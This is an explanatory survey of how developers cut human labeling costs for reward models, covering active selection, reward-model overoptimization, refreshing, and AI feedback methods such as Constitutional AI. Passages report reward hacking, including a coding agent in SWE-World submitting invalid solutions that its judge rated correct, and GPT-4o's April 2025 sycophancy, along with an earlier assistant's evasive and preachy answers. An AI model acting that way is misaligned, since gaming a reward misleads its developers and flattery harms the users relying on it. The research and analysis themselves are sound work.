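*Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, collected no new labels for its reward model. It trained its policy against an existing open reward model with eight billion parameters, using prompts from a public dataset. This avoided paying again for whatever human labor had gone into the reward model. A reward model can carry human judgments over from one system to another, at least for general preferences about answers, although in 2016 Christiano had expected judgments of one system's outputs to be of little use for training a different system.

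## Getting more from each human label

Even with a reward model, the language-model experiments of 2019 to 2022 used thousands or tens of thousands of labels. Researchers have tried to lower the number by learning from episodes nobody judged, choosing questions more carefully, and asking people for more than a choice between two outputs. They have also relied on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of existing text before anyone labels its behavior.

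### Learning from episodes nobody judged

In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the policy receives a reward on only a small fraction of its episodes but should do well on all of them. Amodei and colleagues proposed it in 2016 as a way to study scalable oversight. For example, a person might thoroughly inspect an office-cleaning robot's work after one shift in a hundred, chosen at random so that the inspected shifts resemble the rest. For the other 99 shifts, the training process has to infer the reward from evidence that is easier to collect, such as visible dirt. Comparing this evidence with the inspection results shows how reliable it is.

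The simplest algorithm fits a predictor to the judged episodes and uses its predictions as the reward on the others. This has since become standard practice, with the predictor called a reward model.

*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) addresses the case where the reward is available in some settings and missing in others, as when a self-driving car gets scores on a closed course but not on city streets. A policy first trains in the settings with rewards, and its runs there serve as demonstrations. In the remaining settings, the algorithm alternates between inferring a reward that would explain the demonstrations and training a new policy on it. On simulated control tasks, this worked better than fitting a reward predictor in the settings with rewards and applying it elsewhere. But the policy had unlimited practice where rewards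 were available, so the experiments don't show how many human labels the method would save.

*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) later applied the idea to recorded behavior. One of its methods fits a reward to a few annotated episodes and assigns zero reward to everything else. The name "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" has largely disappeared from work on language models.

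Developers can also make new training examples out of old labels. *Limited Preference Data* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) started with 1,000 labeled pairs. A language model represents each answer internally as a list of numbers, and small random changes to these lists produced more preferred and rejected examples. Reward models trained with these examples did better than ones trained on extra pairs that a language model had written and labeled. But the new examples stay close to answers that people have already judged, so they are unlikely to show what people think of very different answers.

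### Choosing what to ask

Active selection means asking people about the outputs where their answer is likely to be most informative. Suppose ten reward models, trained on the same labels from different random starting points, each predict the chance that a person will prefer the first of two answers:

| Pair of answers | Predictions | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| A clear answer and a garbled one | All ten models give 95% | 0 bits |
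| Two equally good phrasings | All ten models give 50% | 0 bits |
| A detailed answer and a short one | Five models give 90%, five give 10% | 0.53 bits |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The uncertainty of a prediction *p*, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

We calculate how much a label would reveal about which models are right by subtracting the average uncertainty of the separate predictions from the uncertainty of the average prediction. For the detailed and short answers, the average prediction is 50%, with an uncertainty of 1 bit, and each separate prediction has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits, so the label would reveal 0.53 bits. If the person picks the detailed answer, the five models that favored it become nine times as credible as the other five. The person's choice between the two equally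 good phrasings is just as hard to predict, but it can't separate the models because they all made the same prediction.

A cruder rule picks the pair with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the average prediction. This needs only one reward model. But it gives the two phrasings the same priority as the detailed and short answers, so it can waste labels on pairs that everyone would choose between almost at random.

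*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tested the cruder rule in a simulation. The simulation had 100 items with hidden values and judges who chose less reliably when two values were close. The best method, Swiss InfoGain, works in rounds, like a chess tournament. After each round it updates the scores and uses p(1 − p) to choose the next pairs, stopping when no informative pairs remain. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The usual approach of fitting scores to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better.

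That is a sevenfold saving, but on an unusual task. A hundred items form only 4,950 different pairs, so the random method used each pair three or four times. A reward model has to score outputs that nobody has compared, and the simulation didn't test this. Swiss InfoGain also needs the answers from one round to choose the pairs for the next, whereas a developer can prepare random pairs in advance.

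### Large savings and failed ones

The largest reported reduction in human labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team trained a nine-billion-parameter model on prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched the performance of a standard method that used 200,000.

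The standard method collects all its labels on the starting model's answers. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this wastes expensive feedback, because training can't change what it explores as it learns. Asghari and colleagues instead updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, which form 120 pairs. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model then predicted which answer in each pair would be chosen, and the method selected the pair on which their predictions varied most for labeling. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

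Frequent updates without active selection also beat the standard method, so selection accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The labels came from a larger model trained on real human feedback rather than from people, who may be less consistent. Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but they extended the standard method's curve from 200,000 labels to a billion to get that figure, which is too far to give the prediction much weight. They report that earlier studies of active selection found savings of two to five times.

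Active selection does not always help. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues chose clips by how much several reward models disagreed about them, and on some tasks this made the results worse. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection on four language models with up to seven billion parameters, using labels from other models. Active selection gave no consistent advantage in harmlessness, helpfulness or following instructions. In one harmlessness test, the smallest model beat its starting version 85% of the time after training on random pairs and 66% of the time after training on actively selected ones.

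Active selection also lengthened each cycle of labeling and training from 9 seconds to 181. On one chip, at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, the extra time costs about 19 cents, while a one-minute human judgment at $20 an hour costs 33 cents. With human labelers, active selection would therefore have paid for itself by saving one judgment per cycle, but it didn't reliably save any.

The choice of rule may explain part of this failure. Oh and colleagues selected the prompts for which the policy was least certain of its response, and then the pairs with the largest predicted gap in quality. A large gap makes the person's choice easier to predict, so the p(1 − p) rule would have avoided many of those pairs. They also trained the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model, an approach that Asghari and colleagues couldn't make competitive. Active selection therefore seems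 able to beat random selection, but only with a good estimate of what the reward model has yet to learn. It also helped Oh and colleagues in one fragile case, where random selection sometimes wrecked a two-billion-parameter model's general abilities and active selection prevented this.

### Asking for more than a choice

Christiano suggested in the Arbital essay experimenting with different kinds of feedback to find the most efficient. Asking people to rank several answers already got more information from the time they spent reading.

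In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues asked people to mark the passages they liked or disliked in long answers and to tick reasons from a list. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite produced a training pair, with the revised answer preferred to the one before it.

People took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two answers and 455 seconds, only 9% longer, to choose and mark passages. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer, so a pair of answers could yield 10.4 training pairs instead of one. Human judges preferred the resulting model to one trained on plain choices. It was rated 169 points higher, which on the chess rating scale means winning about 73% of comparisons. However, the test used only 40 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap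 runs from 4 to 247 points.

The resulting model trained on 1,303 rewritten pairs, nearly five times the 277 plain choices, but the larger number wasn't the main reason for the improvement. When CH-Wang and colleagues used only as many rewritten pairs as plain choices, the rating fell by just 14 points, well within the margin of error. The gain probably came from the content of the pairs. Two ordinary answers often have different strengths, so a choice between them reveals little about why one is better, while a rewrite fixes a specific fault.

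### Labels that select what a model can already do

CH-Wang and colleagues compare ordinary preference training to natural selection, because the training makes a trait more common only if it already appears in some of the model's outputs. This helps explain why a few thousand labels can change a model's behavior so much. The model has already learned many styles and skills in pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which ones people want. This is consistent with the finding by Ziegler and colleagues that 5,000 labels taught a writing style as well as 20,000 did.

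Oh and colleagues suspect that pretraining also explains why random selection did so well. If nearly any pair of answers shows the difference between a wanted and an unwanted style, searching for the best pair helps little. They didn't vary the amount of pretraining, so this remains a guess.

Relying on pretraining works much less well when the model rarely produces the desired behavior. If a model does the right thing in one answer out of ten, 18% of random pairs contain exactly one good answer for a person to pick. If it does so in one answer out of 10,000, only about one pair in 5,000 contains a good answer, so people labeling 50,000 pairs would reward the behavior about ten times. Developers then need a better way to find or create good outputs, because labeling more ordinary ones won't help much.

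### A small share of carefully checked labels

Using more public preference pairs could save labor, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that it barely helped. In an early version of their project, a reward model trained on 12 million extra uncurated pairs did no better than one trained on the small starting set.

The researchers got much more out of 40 million pairs of public data by having people check a small part of it. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. They could use search engines and language models, and had to check facts and have code run, but they made the final judgment themselves. The researchers then trained a reward model, found the verified pairs it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs in the unverified pool. Language models labeled those pairs, using the most similar human-verified pairs as examples. After eight rounds, reward models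 and language models sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work, leaving 26 million for training.

The resulting eight-billion-parameter reward model outperformed all earlier open reward models, including those with 70 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. An early version trained on 290,000 curated pairs also beat the previous best. Tests on the first round suggest that the human work mattered most. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3.

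The quality of the checking also mattered. In a separate comparison, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they had notes on what to look for, and 3.2 points when they had the full procedure and its tools. The three groups of pairs initially differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain is much larger than that difference.

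Liu and colleagues put the cost of a human-checked pair at between $0.10 and $0.70. Even 500,000 pairs at the higher price would cost $350,000, or about 1.3 cents for each of the 26 million pairs used in training. The actual cost was probably lower, because fewer than 20 people checked roughly 100,000 pairs in total, at 2,000 to 3,000 a week over about nine months. Some of the researchers also labeled pairs without pay.

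### Long expert tasks

These savings were measured mostly on short answers that a person can judge in minutes. Liu and colleagues' labelers spent at most five minutes on a pair and discarded the pairs they couldn't decide. For questions that needed an expert, the researchers relied on language models with tools instead of paying experts. Asghari and colleagues leave AI agents and longer conversations to future work, and Oh and colleagues didn't test code generation or long reasoning.

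Reducing the number of labels saves more money when each label is expensive, but long tasks also make active selection more expensive. In the earlier example, a long episode costs $7.50 to run and an expert judgment costs $100. With two random outputs, each label costs $115. If the policy produces 16 outputs so that the method can pick the best pair, each label costs $220. If selection cut the number of labels needed tenfold, the bill would still fall from $5.75 million for 50,000 labels to $1.1 million for 5,000. If selection were no better than chance, the bill would rise to $11 million. To break even, selection has to cut the number of labels nearly in half.

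Waiting is another obstacle. Collecting 5,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 78 rounds. If experts need a working day for each batch, that is more than three months. Random pairs can be prepared in advance, so experts could all judge them at the same time. Larger batches would shorten the wait, but more of the labels would be out of date.

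## Why reward models keep needing new labels

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested whether a policy could keep training on a reward model that received no new labels. They gave one version of their system all its labels at the start of training, while the standard version received them throughout. The version with early labels performed poorly. In *Pong*, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. Because the labels were simulated, careless labelers can't explain the result. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and the researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

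In the standard version, people provided about half as many labels per step each time the number of training steps doubled. On this schedule, going from 25 million steps to 50 million takes roughly as many new labels as going from 10 million to 20 million. Labeling continues throughout training, but the total number of labels grows far more slowly than the number of steps.

### Two ways a reward model fails

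A reward model learns from the policy's earlier outputs, and training then changes the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better among the labeled ones, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then writes answers longer than any that people have judged, and their scores keep rising after their quality has stopped improving. This mismatch between the outputs people labeled and those the policy now produces is called distribution shift.

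*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels on the starting model's outputs. If the reward model can't match human preferences exactly, training keeps its errors small on those outputs, even if that makes them larger on outputs the policy may produce later.

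Optimization also selects for the reward model's errors. Suppose a policy writes 16 equally good answers, and the reward model scores some too high and others too low. The answer with the highest score will be one that the model overrates. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many thousands of times, which makes the overrated behavior more common. *SWE-World* (2026) trained a coding agent against a model that judged its solutions without running them. After about 20 training steps, the agent began submitting short, invalid solutions that the judge rated as correct.

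Gao and colleagues calculate that if the reward model's errors were purely random and varied as much as true quality does, true quality would rise half as much as the score and would never fall. In their experiments, it eventually fell, which they attribute mainly to distribution shift.

### How far a policy can safely move

Measuring this decline with people would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters as a "gold" judge and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimized against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold judge.

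Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimization had moved the policy. This is the log ratio from the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, averaged over the policy's outputs. If every output the policy produces has become about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the starting model, the divergence is 10. Because the divergence behaves like a squared distance, they took its square root, *d*, which is about 3.2 in this case.

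They tested two kinds of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The other kind was reinforcement learning. These curves fitted the gold score *R*, counted from the starting model's average:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly true quality improves, and β how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope for best-of-n is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). The slope for reinforcement learning is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Past the peak, the reward model's score can keep rising while true quality falls.

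If α is 1 and β is 0.4, quality under reinforcement learning peaks at a distance of 4.5, with a gold score of 1.8. If β is 0.3 instead, quality peaks at a distance of 10.3, with a gold score of 3.1. A slightly more robust reward model can therefore support much more training before quality starts to fall.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α under reinforcement learning hardly changed, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Penalizing KL divergence worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

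Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve describing it in reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods.

A formula for the effect of labels arrived in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

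√min(log M, K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, moving the policy further brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimization. They proved bounds of this form in a simplified model. They also tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained at least 97% of the variation in the results.

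A large stock of initial labels is therefore a poor substitute for new ones. In the simplest version of the formula, going from 50,000 labels to 5 million raises the achievable gain by only about 19%. But the proof assumes that developers choose which pairs to label without knowing which outputs are good. Labels collected during training don't fit this assumption, because earlier labels have already moved the policy toward better outputs.

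### What a refresh buys

To refresh a reward model, developers collect labels on the current policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If *k* reward models each guide the policy over a distance of d/k, the total gain is

R = k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The refreshes add βd log k to the gain. At the distance where a single reward model would peak, the gain without refreshes is βd, so two rounds give 69% more than one, and four rounds give 139% more. These figures hold if α and β stay the same, meaning that each new reward model is as good near the current policy as the first was near the starting model. That probably takes about as many new labels each time. If so, the cost of labeling grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the benefit grows only with the logarithm of that number.

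*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated refreshes using a gold judge in place of people. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round. For most methods the gains faded after three rounds, and every method left some overoptimization after four. Training each new reward model on all the labels so far worked much better than using only the latest ones, so old labels keep some of their value. The policy had 410 million parameters, and a larger one might find errors in the reward model that this one missed.

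### Weekly labeling at Anthropic and Meta

By 2022, AI companies were already refreshing their reward models with human labels. Anthropic did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Its researchers first collected about 140,000 comparisons, mostly of outputs from 52-billion-parameter models. They then updated the reward model and policy roughly weekly for about five weeks, and gathered another 22,000 comparisons of the new policies' answers.

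One of their experiments shows how soon a reward model can become unreliable. They trained separate reward models on two halves of the initial comparisons, optimized a policy against one, and scored the policy with the other. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model it was optimized against gave it higher scores. Each half had about 70,000 labels, so this happened after only around two samples per label. But a gap between the scores doesn't mean the policy was getting worse, and this test would not detect errors that both reward models shared.

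Bai and colleagues tested whether newer labels helped because they were better or only because there were more of them, using two sets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the earliest models. The other was split evenly among the earliest models, later models that chose the best of several answers, and the weekly updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed set. The researchers suspect their labelers improved during the project, which may account for part of the difference.

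Meta did the same on a larger scale for its chat model Llama 2. According to *Llama 2* (2023), people labeled comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF. Because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without labels on the latest model's answers, the developers collected these before each new round of training. They gathered 1,418,091 comparisons, or about 100,000 per batch. If each took two minutes, one person would need 47,000 hours to label them all, or more than 20 years of full-time work.

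The labels also become harder to learn from as the policy improves. Anthropic's final reward model predicted people's choices 74% of the time on answers from the earliest models, but only 67% on answers from the weekly updated ones. At Meta, later pairs of answers were harder to tell apart. Meta's helpfulness reward model was right about 81% of the time when labelers found one answer significantly better, and 55% when they saw almost no difference. Even so, the model's accuracy was still improving with more labels when Meta finished, and the developers thought it could improve further.

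Some of these labels also showed whether a new version of the model was better than the old one, because Meta took the two answers in a comparison from different versions. The developers would have needed people for that test anyway.

### Labels from users

A company with millions of users can get new labels almost for free. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the answers they rate always come from a current model. In April 2025, OpenAI added these ratings as an extra reward signal when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT.

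The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting it. User ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

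Up-to-date labels couldn't prevent this failure, because users were rating whether they liked an answer, not whether it was good for them. The gold-judge experiments exclude such failures by design, since they treat the labels as correct. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

The cheaper checks also missed the model's sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were good. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to give expert testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and consider letting volunteers try some models before release. The ratings had cost almost nothing, but OpenAI needed skilled people to make sure that they rewarded the right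 behavior.

### Refreshing with less human work

Researchers have looked for ways to keep a reward model accurate without collecting new labels. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old labels but give more weight to those on answers that the policy has become more likely to write. If the policy is now three times as likely to write one answer in a pair and twice as likely to write the other, that pair counts six times as much as before. They then retrain the reward model on the reweighted labels. This improved the final policy in experiments on summarization and chat. The method is less dependable once the policy has changed a lot, because a few old labels then get most of the weight, and reweighting can't show what people think of a kind of answer that isn't in the data.

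Other methods use information about the current policy. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the policy's latest answers during training, without new labels for those answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal calculations. For video generators, *CoRe* (2026) updates the reward model five to ten times for every update of the generator and uses human-preferred real videos as a fixed reference. The gap between the scores of generated and real videos stayed near zero with these updates, but grew when the reward model didn't change. All three methods still depend on earlier human preferences.

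Averaging several reward models (an ensemble) also helps. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reduces the harm from errors that differ between the models. Averaging can't remove errors they share. If half of each model's error variance is common to all of them, averaging ten models reduces the variance by 45%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that ensembles work better when their members differ in pretraining as well as later training, but that all members still share some failures.

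A model can also revise the grading itself. *EvoRS* (2026) examines the policy's outputs during training to find flaws in the reward system, then changes the system to correct them. In one test, a model that started with a score of 64.5 scored 62.0 after training with a comparison method and 66.4 after training with *EvoRS*. In the writing experiments, exploitation of the reward increased under a fixed reward system but stayed lower under *EvoRS*.

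These results suggest that developers can refresh a reward model with much less human labor than in 2022 and 2023. Asghari and colleagues achieved a tenfold saving with model-written labels, partly by updating the reward model continually. Some developers avoid further human labeling by using AI-written labels, rewards that a program can check, or someone else's reward model. Keeping a reward model unchanged is less risky if the policy doesn't change much. Because of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI shifted some of the remaining work from rating answers to testing whether the whole set of rewards produces the right behavior. None of this shows how many human labels the leading companies still buy.

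The cost of a refresh also depends on how easily people can recognize success. In the robotics system *EvoHIL* (2026), people still confirm during training that the robot has succeeded, and the reward model learns from these confirmations. Such labels cost little when a person can see the result at a glance. If each label instead takes an hour of an expert's time at $100 an hour, four refreshes of 5,000 labels each would cost $2 million.

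## Replacing human labels with AI feedback

With AI feedback, a developer can update a reward model without hiring or waiting for human labelers. People write down how to judge outputs, usually as principles in plain language, and a model picks which of two outputs better follows them. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, or the policy directly, as they would use human choices. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

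The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers an output with the probability that an AI judge prefers it. How well this works depends on how closely the two probabilities match and how any difference between them affects the model during training.

### Constitutional AI

In the best-known version, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. One principle is to prefer the less harmful answer, the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

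The first stage started with a model trained on earlier human labels to be helpful but not to avoid harm. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then picked a principle at random and had the model criticize its own answer and rewrite it. The new answer advised against hacking and called it an invasion of privacy. They repeated this four times for each prompt and trained a new model on the rewritten answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewrites were generally less harmful.

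In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate model received the conversation, a principle, and the two answers as options in a multiple-choice question. The researchers recorded the probability it gave each option, so a label could be 60% for one answer and 40% for the other. This worked much better than recording only which answer it preferred. They then trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train the policy, as in RLHF.

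People still supplied much of the data. They made all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, or 43% of the labels that trained the reward model, while AI made all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. People had also written 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and a model wrote the other 140,335 from examples.

If a person takes one minute per comparison and earns $20 an hour, the AI labels replaced about 3,000 hours of work, worth $61,000. The greater benefit may have been that the researchers could more easily change which answers they rewarded. Anthropic's earlier assistant often dodged sensitive questions because labelers had rewarded evasive answers. Correcting this with human labels would have meant collecting new ones, whereas AI labels only required new principles and more computing. When too much training made the new model preachy, adding lines such as "you are valid,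 valued, and cared for", the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. The answers seemed to improve, though the researchers didn't measure by how much.

Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favors AI feedback, because these crowdworkers had instructions to prefer answers that weren't evasive and the people who labeled the older data didn't.

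### Similar quality at a tenth of the price

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two kinds of labels on the same tasks. At Google, they trained small versions of the language model PaLM 2 on labels from either people or the largest PaLM 2. People then judged the results:

| Measure | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
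| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The starting model's answers were harmless 64% of the time, so both kinds of labels helped, and AI labels helped more.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label for a summary cost 6 cents and a human one 67 cents. They based the AI estimate on GPT-4's price at the time and assumed two readings of about 830 tokens, each followed by a short explanation. They based the human estimate on 304 words of reading at a commercial labeling service's price of about 11 cents per 50 words. They left out the cost of training labelers and setting up the AI judge.

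The researchers had to run the AI judge twice on each pair of summaries because the order of the summaries affected its choice. When they swapped the order, the largest model picked the same position in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. Averaging the two results reduced this bias.

The researchers also tried training without a reward model, which can go out of date. The AI judge scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. However, this method must call the judge for every episode, and a policy can still learn to exploit a fixed judge, as the coding agent in *SWE-World* did.

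### Teaching the model the rules

In Constitutional AI, the principles determine the labels, but the policy is not given the principles during reinforcement learning and has to learn them from the rewards. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the rules directly.

OpenAI started with a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, and trained it to be helpful without any safety data. OpenAI then added the relevant safety rules to each prompt so that the model's reasoning would refer to them. A reward model given the rules filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, which taught it to recall the rules on its own. Finally, the same reward model scored the model's answers during reinforcement learning.

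This procedure used no human-written or human-labeled answers, though people still had to write the rules. OpenAI reports that its model o1, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o both at resisting attempts to get around its safety training and at answering harmless requests. But o1 was also better at reasoning in general, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method.

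Written rules have since become more important at Anthropic too. *Claude's Constitution* describes at length how the company wants its model Claude to behave, and Anthropic treats it as the "final authority" on that subject. Many people and several Claude models helped write it. Claude uses it to produce training data, which Anthropic says includes conversations where the constitution might matter, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. In separate experiments, Anthropic trained models on AI-written documents, including fictional stories and descriptions of who Claude is.

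According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers now use AI judges for other tasks besides labeling preferences, such as evaluating finished models and grading answers against rubrics, some written by experts in the subject.

### What a fixed budget buys

Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of human and AI labels, but a developer can buy many more AI labels for the same money. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of spending a fixed budget on each kind of data.

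A human-labeled pair of answers cost an estimated $1.30. For a synthetic pair, a model with eight billion parameters wrote the prompt and both answers, and a second model with 32 billion parameters voted 32 times on which answer was better. A synthetic pair cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarization, almost all of it for the voting. With $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human pairs for helpfulness or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

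The researchers trained three open models, Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with seven or eight billion parameters. They used budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000 for each kind of data, plus a $13,000 budget for human data, enough for 10,000 pairs. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it directly on the pairs. Another AI judge measured the win rate, or how often the trained model's answer beat a reference answer, on 2,048 test prompts.

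Synthetic data produced most of its improvement in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars. The win rates of Llama and Qwen then leveled off, and Olmo's fell from 88% to 79% at $1,000. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that further examples from the same generator and judge added little new information. The best human dataset had hardly any effect at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

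On summarization, models trained on human data never did as well as models trained on synthetic data. Llama reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with no more than $1,000 of synthetic data. Qwen could already summarize fairly well, and $300 of human data lowered its win rate from 41% to 20%. With $15,600 of human data, its win rate rose to 53%, still well below the synthetic result.

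Mixing the two sources didn't help either. The researchers spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data, which is so much cheaper that even 1% of the budget buys about 1.3 synthetic helpfulness pairs for every human pair. The mixtures nearly always did worse on average than the better of the two sources alone, and for Llama's summaries they did worse than both. Lee and colleagues had also found no gain from adding AI labels to human ones. Both experiments simply pooled the data, whereas the Skywork researchers used human checking more selectively and gained a great deal from it.

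The quality of human data also varied. In one dataset, people's preferences were inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse.

These results may not hold for the leading companies. All the synthetic data came from one small generator, and a more capable one might have raised the ceiling. The human and synthetic datasets also contained different prompts and answers, so the results don't isolate the effect of who chose between the answers.

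The price of human labels is also an assumption. Banerjee and colleagues based it on what crowdworkers cost in a different project, and their conclusions held for prices between $1.00 and $1.60. Human labels can cost much less or much more. At the Skywork project's lowest estimate of 10 cents a pair, 10,000 pairs would cost $1,000, the same as the largest synthetic budget, and human data would look competitive on helpfulness. If each label took an hour of an expert's time at $100, 10,000 labels would cost $1 million.

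### Smaller judges and larger datasets

An AI judge can be much smaller than the model it helps to train. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained judges with 125 million and 500 million parameters on 30% of the human labels in a dataset. The judges then labeled the remaining pairs, and each pair counted in training according to the judge's confidence:

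weight = 2 × P(chosen answer is better) − 1

If the judge gives its choice a probability of 95%, the pair has a weight of 0.9. At 55%, the weight is only 0.1.

The judges agreed with human labels only 63% to 69% of the time, but models trained on their weighted labels did better, on average across four datasets, than models trained on all the human labels. The score was the share of test prompts on which a separate reward model rated the trained model's answer above its answer before preference training. Using the judges' weighted labels instead of all the human labels raised the score from 66.4% to 68.8% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 65.1% to 70.6% for one with seven billion. The weighting may have helped by reducing the influence of pairs on which people's choices are noisy.

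The evidence is limited because each result comes from a single run and no people judged the answers. In most of the tests, the reward model used for scoring came from the Skywork project, so it depended on human-checked pairs. In *ICON²*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) created pairs without a judge by having a model adjust its internal calculations to generate both a preferred and a rejected answer.

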